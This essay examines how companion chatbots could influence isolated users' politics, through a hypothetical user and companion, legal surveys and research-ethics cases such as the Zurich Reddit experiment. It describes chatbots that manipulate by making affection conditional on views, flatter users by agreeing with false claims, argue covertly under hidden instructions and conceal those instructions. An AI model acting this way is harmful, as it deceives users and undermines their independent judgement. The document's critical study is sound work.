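The promise of confidentiality was misleading, but it is unclear whether anybody at the company meant the chatbot to make it. That matters under one influential definition of manipulation, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give in *Online Manipulation* (2019). On their account, one person manipulates another if three conditions hold:

1. The influence on the other person's decision-making is intentional.
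2. It is covert, so the other person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.
3. It works by exploiting a vulnerability in the way that person makes decisions.

Manipulation differs from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly takes away the acceptable alternatives. It leaves people believing that they made up their own minds when somebody else had arranged the result. Susser and colleagues think everyone, not just weak people, has habits, fears and needs that others can exploit, and loneliness is one of many such vulnerabilities.

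This definition is stricter than the everyday one, which doesn't require the influence to be covert. Some things a companion might do could therefore count as manipulation in the everyday sense but not under this definition.

### Four companions

Suppose Derek asks what the council is planning, and Josie tells him what it has announced, what it hasn't decided, and that she can find no sign of a secret contract. If he becomes less suspicious, she has influenced him without wronging him, because she gave him reasons he can check. But honesty requires more than true statements, because a companion that mentioned every crime near an asylum hotel, and never the hotels where nothing happened, could still mislead him.

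Josie might instead tell Derek that she thinks the town should take the asylum seekers, and argue for it. This persuasion is no worse coming from an app than from a leaflet, provided he knows who is behind it. If a campaign paid for the argument and he thinks the subject just came up, he can't take the campaign's interest into account. The strict definition doesn't clearly cover this hidden sponsorship, because an ordinary argument exploits no particular weakness, but it is still wrong because it deceives him about the source.

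Suppose the company designs Josie to be affectionate when Derek criticises the council and cold when he defends it. Josie's affection isn't evidence about asylum policy, so the company is using his need for companionship to bypass his judgement. This is manipulation, and the clearest wrong of the four. Isolation also matters most here, because a man with other friends can more easily put up with an evening of coldness.

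Derek might think, "She goes quiet whenever I stick up for them," and agree anyway because he wants a pleasant evening. The influence is then no longer covert, so it isn't manipulation under the strict definition, but it is still wrong. Guilt-tripping between people works in much the same way, and the victim often knows what is going on. This is a good reason to prefer the broader definition.

A companion that merely agrees with its user is the hardest case to classify. If nobody at the company wants Derek to distrust the council, the strict definition doesn't apply. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), the philosopher Michael Klenk instead defines manipulators as careless, meaning that they want to influence someone and don't care whether their method helps that person see the reasons for a belief or choice. A company that trained Josie to agree because agreement keeps people subscribed would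 come much closer to meeting this definition.

Whether her agreement is wrongful depends on what she agrees with and what the company knows. When Derek says that the country should take in fewer people, she can agree without wronging him, as a friend might. When he says that the council has signed a secret contract, and the model has good evidence that it hasn't, her agreement leaves him with a false belief he would presumably want corrected. If the company knows that its product does this and leaves it unchanged to keep customers, it is at fault even if "manipulation" is the wrong word. This is probably the most common of the four problems, because nobody needs a political aim for it to happen.

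### Is it disrespectful to protect lonely people?

Derek is 54, pays council tax and can vote. If a company decided that he shouldn't discuss politics with a chatbot because he is lonely, he could reasonably feel insulted. Being lonely doesn't make him incompetent, and research hasn't shown that isolated people are easier to persuade. His colleague picks up opinions from people he wants to impress at the pub quiz, and nobody suggests that the colleague needs protection. A ban could also deprive Derek of the only political conversation he has all week, and of any chance that it might correct a mistaken belief.

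The best reply is that a rule against manipulation restricts the company and implies nothing about Derek's competence, just as laws against fraud don't treat its victims as fools. The rule would respect his judgement by barring the company from trying to get around it. It would protect his colleague just as much, and Derek could still ask Josie anything, listen to her arguments and tell her she was wrong without losing her companionship.

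Despite this reply, the objection succeeds against switching off politics for users who seem lonely. To identify those users, a company would have to profile people's loneliness, which would create more of the sensitive data that the attorneys general were worried about.

The right response is less clear if Derek knows that Josie tends to agree with him and he likes her that way, perhaps because he gets enough arguments from his sister. On questions of value, respecting him probably means leaving the setting alone. But when he asks whether the council has signed a secret contract, he is asking for a fact, and a companion that tells him what he hopes to hear isn't respecting his choice.

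## Safeguards in products and in law

A company could avoid most of these wrongs by changing how its companions treat all users, without finding out who is lonely. Some safeguards limit how often political content comes up, and others limit how much it changes people's views. Companies can also help users find someone who might disagree with them, or make it harder for anyone to steer the companion. Legislators have mostly written rules about suicide and children, so an adult like Derek depends more on product design than on law.

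### Leaving politics to the user

The mildest limit on exposure is a rule that a companion may discuss politics but may not bring it up. A provider could put the rule in the system prompt and have a second model check the replies. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* used a similar check to keep its covert arguments from standing out. An AI classifier judged whether each mention of basic income fitted the conversation. If a mention in a reply's last paragraph didn't fit, the software deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it. A companion app could delete unrequested political arguments in the same way.

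The average benefit would probably be small, since eight weeks of covert argument barely changed people's views. The rule would also do nothing about conversations that users start, and Derek keeps bringing up the hotel himself. But he would lose very little under the rule. Josie could still ask whether he had heard back from the council, as a friend would, as long as she didn't then argue a side. The rule should cover memory too, so that when Derek asks an open question in June, the system doesn't give the model the opinion he expressed in March.

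Blocking all political talk would reduce exposure further, but Derek would lose those conversations and might move to a fringe chatbot such as Arya. In tests with extremist beliefs, Arya did far worse than the companion chatbots.

### Balanced answers when the user asks

If Derek does ask about the hotel, much depends on how Josie answers. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has required them to approach political questions objectively and not to steer users towards an agenda of their own. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues.

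Anthropic's document also warns against false balance. A companion that gave the rumour of a secret contract the same weight as the evidence against it would leave Derek no better informed.

A business that builds a companion on somebody else's model can add its own instructions, so these rules may not determine what the character says. The rules written by companies that sell companions may also fail to cover what the characters say. In 2024 Jonathan Hall, the UK's terrorism law reviewer, pointed out that Character.AI's terms barred users from submitting material that promoted terrorism but didn't apply to what its characters generated.

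Users could enjoy a companion less if it were more balanced. In experiments on sycophancy, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them and thought the ones that disagreed were biased. If Josie became more balanced overnight, Derek might feel that his one reliable ally had sided with the council. A company could reduce this problem by introducing the change gradually and keeping the character warm.

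### Warning people about persuasion

A company can also reduce the effect of political conversations by preparing users for them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of a few sentences in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or to emphasise one side. Participants then talked to an AI instructed to change their views. They discussed housing with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second.

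The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 60%. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable additional effect. Trust in generative AI fell by less than a point out of 100, a change that wasn't statistically significant.

"Half" may overstate the benefit. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results on a 100-point scale, the warning reduced the change by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change among people who saw no warning. The 8.4 figure is very uncertain, though (the interval runs from 0.5 to 16.3), and the two averages may weight the topics differently.

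It is also unclear how well the warning would work on a companion's users. The participants had only one conversation with an unfamiliar AI, and the paper reports no results for lonely people. If Derek saw the same warning every night, he would probably stop reading it. The AI always argued against the participant's position, except with people near the middle of the scale, but Josie is more likely to agree with Derek than to argue with him. A warning about her would have to explain that she tends to take his side, and these experiments can't show whether such a warning would help.

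Warnings about chatbot bias can also make people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. A stronger version of the message added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

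The stronger message reduced persuasion by 28% and the milder one by 23%. Among people who saw no message, 34% gave up the mistaken belief completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger one. Both messages reduced persuasion significantly more than a message that mentioned bias without naming a party, so people seem to object to the other party rather than to bias in general.

Participants who read the stronger message wrote more and argued more. Afterwards they trusted AI chatbots slightly less (by 0.10 SD) and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 SD). This would be a loss for Derek if a chatbot were his only source of correction. A warning about hidden persuasion is therefore safer than a warning that a chatbot belongs to the other side, but either could make people resist a sound correction.

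### Reminding people that a companion is not human

Many legislators have instead chosen a message that the companion is not human, which probably does little to reduce political influence. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested labels on policy messages with 1,601 Americans. Hedrih (2026) reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels. The study used written messages rather than conversations, but the result suggests that people resist a source when they think it is trying to persuade them, not just because it is a machine.

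Supporters of reminders mainly want to reduce attachment. New York lawmaker Alex Bores argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI but start to react as if it were human, and that a reminder interrupts this. *Tool or Companion* doesn't test reminders, but it supports part of his argument by contending that treating chatbots as social beings is misleading and may put vulnerable people at risk.

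Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued the opposite in a February 2026 opinion paper. Laestadius says in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that it would be a mistake to assume reminders greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. The researchers also think a reminder that nobody is there could make someone who turned to a chatbot out of loneliness feel worse. According to WUWM, they warn that reminders may encourage people to confide more, although the law doesn't protect what people tell a chatbot as it does what they tell a doctor or lawyer.

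The evidence for and against reminding users that a chatbot is not human is limited. People who are deeply attached to ChatGPT or Replika often already deny that it has human qualities, so they would learn little from a reminder. But an AI outdid human partners at creating closeness only when it was labelled as human. This suggests that knowing a partner is an AI can limit attachment at a first meeting, but it does not show that a notice would do so after two years. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

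The timing and wording of reminders that a chatbot isn't human could matter a great deal for isolated users. Researchers suspect that reminders do less harm in less emotional conversations, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. One bill in the New York State Senate would have required companion chatbots to announce, by voice or in large capitals, that they are unable to feel human emotion. That announcement would be unkind just after Derek had told Josie about his divorce. A plain notice when he opened the app would be gentler, though he might soon ignore it.

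### Long tests and outside audits

In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests, the average risk of chatbots' replies rose over ten messages. Dukić and colleagues therefore want providers to test long conversations before release and to keep monitoring them afterwards. But ten messages are very few compared with Derek's two years of evening chats. A better test would be to give a scripted account months of stored conversations, then ask the chatbot an ordinary question and check whether its answer had moved towards the account's opinions.

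Outside auditors could run the same scripts every month, using accounts with different views and memories. They would need to repeat each conversation many times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose Josie supports the claim about a secret contract in 30% of conversations, and an update raises this to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about this many conversations before the update and the same number after it:

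(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353

Software could run 700 conversations cheaply, but they would test only one claim with one kind of account. Auditors would also miss steering aimed at particular users unless one of their accounts had the memories that triggered it. Reading the chatbot's instructions would be much quicker. Dukić and colleagues want more transparency about system prompts, memory and the goals that companies train their models towards.

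Scripted accounts also protect users' privacy, since nobody has to read Derek's chats. The main risk to isolated users is that an audit could lead the company to change a character suddenly. Someone attached to the old version might experience that as losing a friend.

### Helping the user hear from other people

A companion can provide some of the missing correction, and it can also encourage the user to talk to other people. Josie might tell Derek when the next residents' meeting is, or ask what his sister thinks about the hotel. If he seemed drawn to an extremist group, the company could offer him contact details for an organisation that helps people leave such groups.

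Dukić and colleagues recommend this kind of referral when harm is not imminent. Providers may now see few options between continuing the conversation and closing the account. Closing Derek's account would take away much of his company and probably add to his grievances. Dukić and colleagues also see a possible role for chatbots in prevention, with human involvement and independent evaluation.

The evidence for having companion chatbots suggest human contact is indirect. Conversations with an AI can weaken conspiracy beliefs, but that doesn't show that a lonely user will go to a meeting because a chatbot suggested it. He may have nobody suitable to ring, or may feel that the chatbot is trying to get rid of him. Still, a suggestion he can ignore does much less damage than a report to the police, especially since most people flagged for their views would never have hurt anyone.

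### Limits on the use of private chats

Rules about data can make it harder for outsiders to steer a companion or target its users. A provider could promise not to use chats for political advertising or sell them to campaigns. It could also promise to require any new owner to keep those commitments, since a privacy policy may no longer apply after a bankruptcy.

A provider can also restrict what its business customers do. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the developer of a bot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Its rules already barred people from building applications for political campaigning and lobbying. A political party that openly built a canvassing companion on OpenAI's models would break the same rule, though OpenAI would have to notice to enforce it. Limits on political use of chats are still worth having, even if isolated users are no easier to persuade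 than anyone else, because they take almost nothing away from those users.

### American laws on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires operators to give notice that a companion chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default provide a reminder at least every three hours and take measures against sexual content. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law has no provision on political influence.

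An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have done more for adults. According to the analysis of the July 2025 draft in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), companies would have had to take reasonable steps against emotionally manipulating users to keep them engaged. A California Senate analysis describes a limit on giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals. The enacted law contains neither provision. The first might have covered a companion that turned cold whenever its user defended the council, but only if the company did this to increase engagement.

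The State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) gives adults slightly more protection. Operators must tell all users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if it continues. If Derek lived there, he would get one notice a day during his hour with Josie. Operators must also detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer people to crisis services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Like California's law, it doesn't mention politics.

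Each law's definitions determine whether it covers general assistants. New York excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so a person who used ChatGPT as a companion might have no protection. California's exemption is narrower because it covers bots used "only" for such purposes. Dukić and colleagues recommend basing rules on how a system works and how people use it, which would cover Derek even if he talked to a general assistant. Companies have an interest in the opposite approach, and McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that they are trying to exempt some of their key products from state rules.

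By June 2026, 11 US states had passed chatbot laws, and a similar bill in Hawaii awaited the governor's signature (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). These laws typically require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and require measures to address self-harm for all users, with extra protections for minors. The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any service open to the public that mainly simulates human conversation, not just companion chatbots. Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques", such as building romantic bonds, but only for minors (IAPP). It takes effect in January 2027, as does Oregon's (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*).

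California went further in protecting children in September 2026 with SB 1119. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law also requires annual risk assessments and independent audits, but these concern child safety and the audit reports are confidential. A similar audit could check companion chatbots for adults for political steering, though the public would learn little unless the results were published.

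Congress has also focused on children. The House passed a children's online safety package in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, which also cover chatbots, as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports. A separate Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on its final wording, the draft could remove some of the limited protection that states now give adults.

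### Whether loneliness counts as a vulnerability in EU law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the problem, because it bans some kinds of manipulation whatever the user's age. It has applied since February 2025 and has two relevant parts:

- **Article 5(1)(a)** bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and subliminal ones.
- **Article 5(1)(b)** bans exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

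In both cases, the ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company doesn't have to intend the distortion.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines don't count loneliness as a "specific social situation" under Article 5(1)(b), because anybody can experience it. According to the guidelines, exploiting loneliness could still fall under Article 5(1)(a). The guidelines aren't binding on courts, but national authorities will probably follow them. A lonely user is therefore more likely to be protected if he shows that the technique was manipulative than if he shows that he was vulnerable.

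The EU's rules on political advertising have applied in full since October 2025. They require each advertisement to carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to use data collected from them for online targeting, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions. A campaign that used a user's private chats to choose its message would probably break these rules. The rules cover paid messages and unpaid ones that an organisation designs to influence a vote, but not everything a chatbot might say about politics.

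### Britain and China

In the UK, the Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines, pornography and services where users can encounter each other's content. In a July 2026 study, Dukić and colleagues point out that standalone chatbots often fall outside the Act, and they call on the government to close this gap. Ministers had promised in February to apply the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would help with terrorist material but would not cover most political persuasion, which is legal. Dukić and colleagues also want regulators to consider harm that builds up over repeated conversations, which a check of individual replies could miss.

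China has proposed much broader rules. In December 2025 its internet regulator published a draft covering AI that imitates human personality and interacts with people emotionally. It would ban emotional manipulation and "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and forbid companies from designing products to replace human contact. These protections would apply to adults. But the draft would also ban content that endangers national security or damages the country's honour, so the same rules would help the state control what companions say about politics.

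| Rule | Does it protect adults? | Does it cover political influence? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Yes, mainly against self-harm | No |
| New York's companion law | Yes, with self-harm measures and reminders | No |
| California's SB 1119 | No, it concerns children | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes | Only manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
| EU political advertising rules | Yes | Yes, if someone pays for the message or designs it to influence a vote |
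| UK Online Safety Act | Often not on standalone chatbots | Not ordinary, lawful persuasion |
| China's 2025 draft rules | Yes | Yes, but they also restrict criticism of the state |

### A companion that asks for a vote

Suppose a companion chatbot urges a user to vote for a particular party a week before an election and says it will be hurt if he doesn't. This message would not violate the companion chatbot laws in California or New York, because the user knows the chatbot isn't human and neither of them has mentioned self-harm.

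Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act probably wouldn't help Derek unless he were vulnerable for another reason, such as disability or extreme poverty. His case would be stronger under Article 5(1)(a), because Josie uses emotional pressure instead of reasons. But a regulator would also have to show that the pressure appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision and was likely to cause significant harm. The Act describes such harm mainly in terms of health and money. Even if Josie's methods were disgraceful, it would be hard to argue that voting for a lawful party counts as significant harm.

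Whether the advertising rules apply depends on who was behind the message. If the party had paid for it, the message Derek saw would have to carry a label and the sponsor's name. If the company's owner had told Josie to support the party, the rules would probably still apply, because they include campaigns that an organisation runs in-house. The AI Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, although the Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay them. If Josie had simply picked up Derek's leanings and repeated them warmly, probably neither set of rules would apply, because nobody had designed her to influence the vote.

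The Online Safety Act probably wouldn't help him in Britain either. A party that paid for the message would generally have to include an imprint, a short statement of who was responsible. The case would hardly arise in China, which has no competitive national elections.

These laws do little to stop a company from making a chatbot's affection depend on how a user votes, and nothing to stop the chatbot from accidentally reinforcing the user's political views. Legislators could ban the first practice without banning political conversation. Product tests are better suited to the second problem, because a law that punished every instance of political agreement would be absurd.

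### Free expression

A ban on companion chatbots discussing elections would face serious legal problems in the United States. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its subject, and they give political speech the strongest protection. The law is less settled on whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a case, that Character.AI's output was speech. But users have their own interest in receiving information, whatever rights the company has.

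This objection is weaker against rules on conduct. A company could still publish any political argument if it had to disclose its sponsors or was barred from making a chatbot's affection conditional on how a user votes. Legislators would need to define conditional affection narrowly, since a chatbot may sound disappointed for many innocent reasons.

A legal duty to be balanced would be riskier, because the government would have to define balance. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that President Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. A future administration could have the opposite complaint. Companies can voluntarily adopt and publish standards of balance, so that users and auditors can judge the results without an official deciding which answer about asylum is neutral.

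### The privacy cost of detecting loneliness

Special rules for lonely users would require companies to find out who is lonely. A company could look for clues in private chats, such as how often a user mentions family or says that nobody has called, but it would then hold a record of the user's loneliness alongside their political opinions. Hackers who stole the database, or a new owner who misused it, could use these records to find the people the rules were meant to protect.

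New York already requires operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, where the danger may be immediate and operators respond by referring the user to a crisis service. The case for searching chats for loneliness is much weaker, because isolated people haven't turned out to be easier to persuade and it is unclear what a company should do once it has identified them. China's draft rules would nevertheless require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, which means continually analysing intimate conversations.

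Most of the useful safeguards don't need this information. For every user, a company can disclose sponsors, correct false claims and stop companions from making their affection depend on the user's politics. It could also let people choose how often their companion disagrees with them on matters of opinion. Derek could then ask Josie to argue with him more, and the company wouldn't have to work out how often he speaks to his sister.

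## How to study the risk without harming isolated people

An experiment that would settle the question is easy to describe. Researchers would recruit several thousand companion chatbot users, some isolated and some not. For a randomly chosen half, the chatbot would argue about asylum every evening for a year. Researchers would then compare how much the views of isolated users and other users had changed.

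An ethics board would be very unlikely to approve this experiment, because researchers would be trying to change vulnerable people's politics through a relationship those people value. If it worked, Derek might fall out with his sister over an opinion the researchers had picked for him. Finding out that they had scripted Josie for a year could hurt him too. An experiment on radicalisation would also endanger people who had never agreed to take part.

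### Who is vulnerable

Ethics committees often treat vulnerability as a property of whole groups, such as prisoners or people with a mental illness. A committee can check group membership quickly but learns little from it about each participant. The group "lonely people", for example, would include both Derek and a widower who has stopped eating.

The bioethicist Florencia Luna prefers to think of vulnerability in layers. A layer is anything about people or their circumstances that raises their risk of harm in a particular setting, and one person may have several. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* repeats Luna's example: a woman isn't vulnerable simply because she is a woman, but she is if she lives in a country that limits women's reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and illiterate.

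In a study of companion chatbots, Derek might have four layers of vulnerability, none of which stops him from understanding a consent form. Each has its own remedy. He has nobody at home to ask whether the study sounds dodgy, so he could be given an independent adviser to ring. He would miss Josie and might agree to more than he wanted in order to keep her, so the study could leave Josie unchanged. He is already angry about the hotel, so the study could use a topic other than asylum. Few people would put him right if the study left him with a false belief, so it could end with a careful explanation.

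Layers of vulnerability can also affect each other. If a study made Derek surer that the council was lying, he might stop ringing his sister and so be corrected even less often. *Layered vulnerability and researchers' responsibilities*, which draws on research with Kenyan adolescents living with HIV, adds that some vulnerabilities become clear only once a study is under way. Somebody therefore has to keep checking for them after the study is approved.

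Leaving lonely people out of studies also wrongs them, though it would be the simplest way to protect them. *Shared decision making in mental health* describes how the label "vulnerable" can lead to stigma, overprotection and then exclusion from research, so that little is known about the people it was meant to protect. Companies would test their safeguards on people with busy social lives, then sell the product to isolated people like Derek. Leaving him out would also insult him, as a ban on political chat would.

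### The University of Zurich experiment

The best-known example of how not to study persuasion by AI took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The programmer Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the number of comments at 1,783. The team measured success by counting "deltas", the symbols that people award to comments that change their view. Nobody on the forum knew about the experiment, but the team told the AI in its instructions that the users had consented.

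Some of the accounts had invented life stories. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The forum's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university.

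The researchers replied that the forum's users ask for arguments against their views, that the research team had read every comment before posting it, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible. They admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments but thought the subject was important enough to justify breaking it.

The first point has some force, since a person who asks strangers to change their mind has agreed to a good deal of persuasion. But they hadn't agreed to invented testimony from a rape victim. The researchers also didn't need invented testimony to find out whether AI arguments persuade people, because they could have posted the arguments without a life story. They could also have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first.

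The study was also weak as science. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, records a complaint that the researchers couldn't be sure they were talking to humans rather than other bots. It also suggests that asking each person for consent may not be enough in an online community, because undisclosed AI can damage norms that the members share. A forum for honest argument becomes less useful to all its members once they suspect that a commenter who claims to be a rape victim is a program.

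The moderators quoted the university as first saying that the project yielded important insights and that its risks were minimal. The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator but said it couldn't block publication. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers later apologised.

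A year earlier, in April 2024, an ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. This advice wasn't binding. The university says the researchers are responsible because the lead researcher left in September and started the experiment only afterwards. It has since promised stricter reviews and says it will consult online communities before experiments on them.

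### Consent to persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* also used an AI with hidden instructions, but its participants knew they were in a study. The researchers told them before they signed up how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information. An automatic system alerted the team to unsafe conversations. Review boards at Yale and Columbia ruled the study exempt, a category for research that needs less oversight because the risk is low.

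The participants didn't know that the subject was basic income or which side their chatbot would take. In simulated exchanges, the platform's default model also kept its instructions confidential when asked. Most people would probably forgive this in an assistant they had used for a few weeks. It would be more serious if Derek asked Josie whether she was trying to change his mind and she avoided the question.

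The American Political Science Association (APSA) adopted principles in 2020 that help to separate the two cases. APSA's *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research* counts failing to tell people that they are in a study as deception. It doesn't forbid deception, but asks researchers to consider five things:

- whether the study needs it
- whether the risk of harm is more than minimal
- whether people would plausibly refuse if they knew everything
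- whether the researchers can explain themselves afterwards
- who has power over whom

If a study could do more than minimal harm, deception requires "exceptional justification".

Whatever the size of the harm, the Zurich experiment failed to respect refusal, because the forum it used had already banned AI comments. Desposato (2018) found in *Subjects and Scholars’ Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments* that both scholars and the public disliked deception and experiments without consent. In some cases, half of the respondents said they would rather not be in a typical field experiment without agreeing to it.

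The eight-week experiment does much better, because participants agreed to possible persuasion and the researchers hid only the details. But the two exemptions wouldn't apply to a study of isolated people and their companion chatbots. APSA also says researchers can't hand their ethical judgement over to a review board. When a study has to hide something, APSA suggests asking a small group of people similar to the participants to assess the plan first, or letting participants withdraw their data once they learn what was hidden. Here, that group should be isolated people who use companion chatbots.

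### What each design can show

No safe design answers the whole question, but several answer part of it.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show | Main risk to isolated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | How a chatbot replies to someone who seems isolated | Whether the reply changes anyone's mind | None directly |
| Donated chat logs | How often politics comes up, and who raises it | Whether the chats changed the user's views | Exposure of private conversations |
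| Surveys over time | Whether isolation, chatbot use or a new opinion came first | Whether something unmeasured caused all three | Small, if the answers stay confidential |
| Two weeks without AI | What giving up chatbots does to views and human contact | Which conversations had the effect | Losing company |
| Trials on harmless topics or towards accurate beliefs | Whether the same argument moves isolated people further | Whether the result holds for asylum | Small |
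| Loneliness measured in existing trials | The same, in a large sample | What a long relationship adds | Small |

Simulated users are the obvious place to start because nobody can get hurt. Windeler and Rice use them to test replies to people at risk of radicalisation. Researchers could adapt the method by giving two scripted accounts identical opinions and storing in one account's memory that the user lives alone and rarely sees anyone. If the chatbot agreed more readily with that account, isolated users would get a worse product even if they were no easier to persuade.

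Donated logs could show how often people discuss politics with companions, which is the most important missing figure. But the logs also contain other people's secrets. Derek's sister, for example, never agreed to let a university read about her marriage. A program on the user's own device could avoid this problem by counting political conversations and sending the researchers only the totals. People might well agree to that. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 326 of the 442 participants who answered the final survey shared a record of their time on ChatGPT and the number of messages when asked. Fewer people would presumably share the conversations themselves.

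In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people instead of giving it to them. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users and randomly assigned 625 to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers also checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The longer break made people slightly less lonely. If researchers added a few questions about politics, the same design could test whether people's political views change, or whether they hear more disagreement, when they have no chatbot to talk to.

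Paying people to stop using a chatbot has problems that would probably be worse with companions. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, perhaps because the one-day group's bonus was $5.71 rather than $80. About 19% of those who finished in the two-week group had broken the rules. Everybody in the study was willing to stop for $40 a week, and most used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. Someone who depends on a companion would be more likely to refuse, so a similar study of companions would miss the people it was meant to study. Anyone dependent who did agree would lose two weeks of company.

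Researchers can test persuasion without doing much damage if they choose harmless topics. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued about topics such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change the AI's mind, and it persuaded them more. If isolated people treat a companion more like a person than others do, they might argue back more. The researchers could have checked this at no risk to anyone by including a short loneliness scale.

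Researchers could also have the chatbot argue only for accurate beliefs, so that anyone it persuaded would end up better informed. But isolated people may be especially receptive to conspiracy theories as well as unusually resistant to reassurance. A chatbot that only reassures people would test only the resistance, so the trial might miss an important difference between isolated people and others.

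In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The AI could move belief either way, and later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments in favour. But a correction that works on average can still fail for a few people, and isolated people have fewer friends who might correct them afterwards. Fictional topics may be safer. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) used invented everyday scenarios and gave participants a full explanation afterwards. A trial could similarly invent a town whose council might be hiding something and measure which participants believe that it is.

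The least expensive design is to add a few questions to trials that will happen anyway. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with debaters and canvassers that involved 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Asking three questions about loneliness and two about social contact before the conversation would take about a minute. Researchers would have to ask about both, because questions about loneliness alone would not identify people like the two brothers on their farm.

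### Isolation can't be randomised

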